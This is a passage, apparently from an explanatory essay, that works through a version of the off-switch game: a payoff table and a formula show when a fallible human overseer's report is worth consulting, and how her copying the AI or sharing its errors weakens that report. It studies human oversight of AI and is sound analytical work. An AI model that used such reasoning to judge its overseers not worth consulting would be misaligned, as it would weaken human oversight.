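or 99.4%. Together they clear a bar that neither clears alone.

The next table shows the average value of modern code in the dangerous game, with and without a human who is right 95% of the time.

| How often the AI guesses correctly | AI alone | AI and human | Value of the human's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
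| 99% | 0 | 2.23 | 2.23 |
| 99.9% | 2.25 | 2.36 | 0.11 |

When the AI knows little, her report is worth nothing for modern code, because even together they can't be sure enough. The report becomes useful once the AI is right about 84% of the time, and is worth most just before the AI can manage without her. A fallible overseer's knowledge can therefore gain value as the AI learns, although a perfect report never does in this game. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025), which studies AI agents facing an adversary, finds that an agent typically asks more often when it is more uncertain, as in the original off-switch game. But here, an AI that knew too little would have no reason to ask her about modern code.

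All this depends on her having her own evidence. If the AI shows her its guess and she repeats it, her answer adds no evidence, and the guess is still right 90% of the time. Running modern code then has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 500 = −45.5. An AI that mistook her answer for independent confirmation would be 99.4% sure and run the code. It would be counting the same evidence twice, a mistake that doctors who use an algorithm can also make.

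She doesn't have to copy the AI often to do damage. Suppose she repeats its guess in a share c of cases and otherwise relies on her own evidence. When both say "2.0", the odds that they are right are

0.90 × (c + 0.95(1 − c)) / ( 0.10 × (c + 0.05(1 − c)) ).

These odds exceed the 100 to 1 needed to run modern code only if c is below about 3.8%. If she copies the AI one time in ten, the answer they agree on is right 98.3% of the time, which is too low. An AI that needs her evidence should therefore ask "Which version are you running?" before it shows her its own guess.

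Even an overseer who never sees the AI's guess may share its mistakes. Suppose both rely on the same out-of-date inventory of the company's computers, and she is wrong only in cases where the AI is wrong too. She is still right 95% of the time and the AI 90%, but when they agree they are right only 94.7% of the time. Their separate track records would be the same if their errors were independent, so a company could tell the difference only by counting how often both are wrong at once. That would happen about 5 times in a thousand with independent errors and 50 with the shared inventory.
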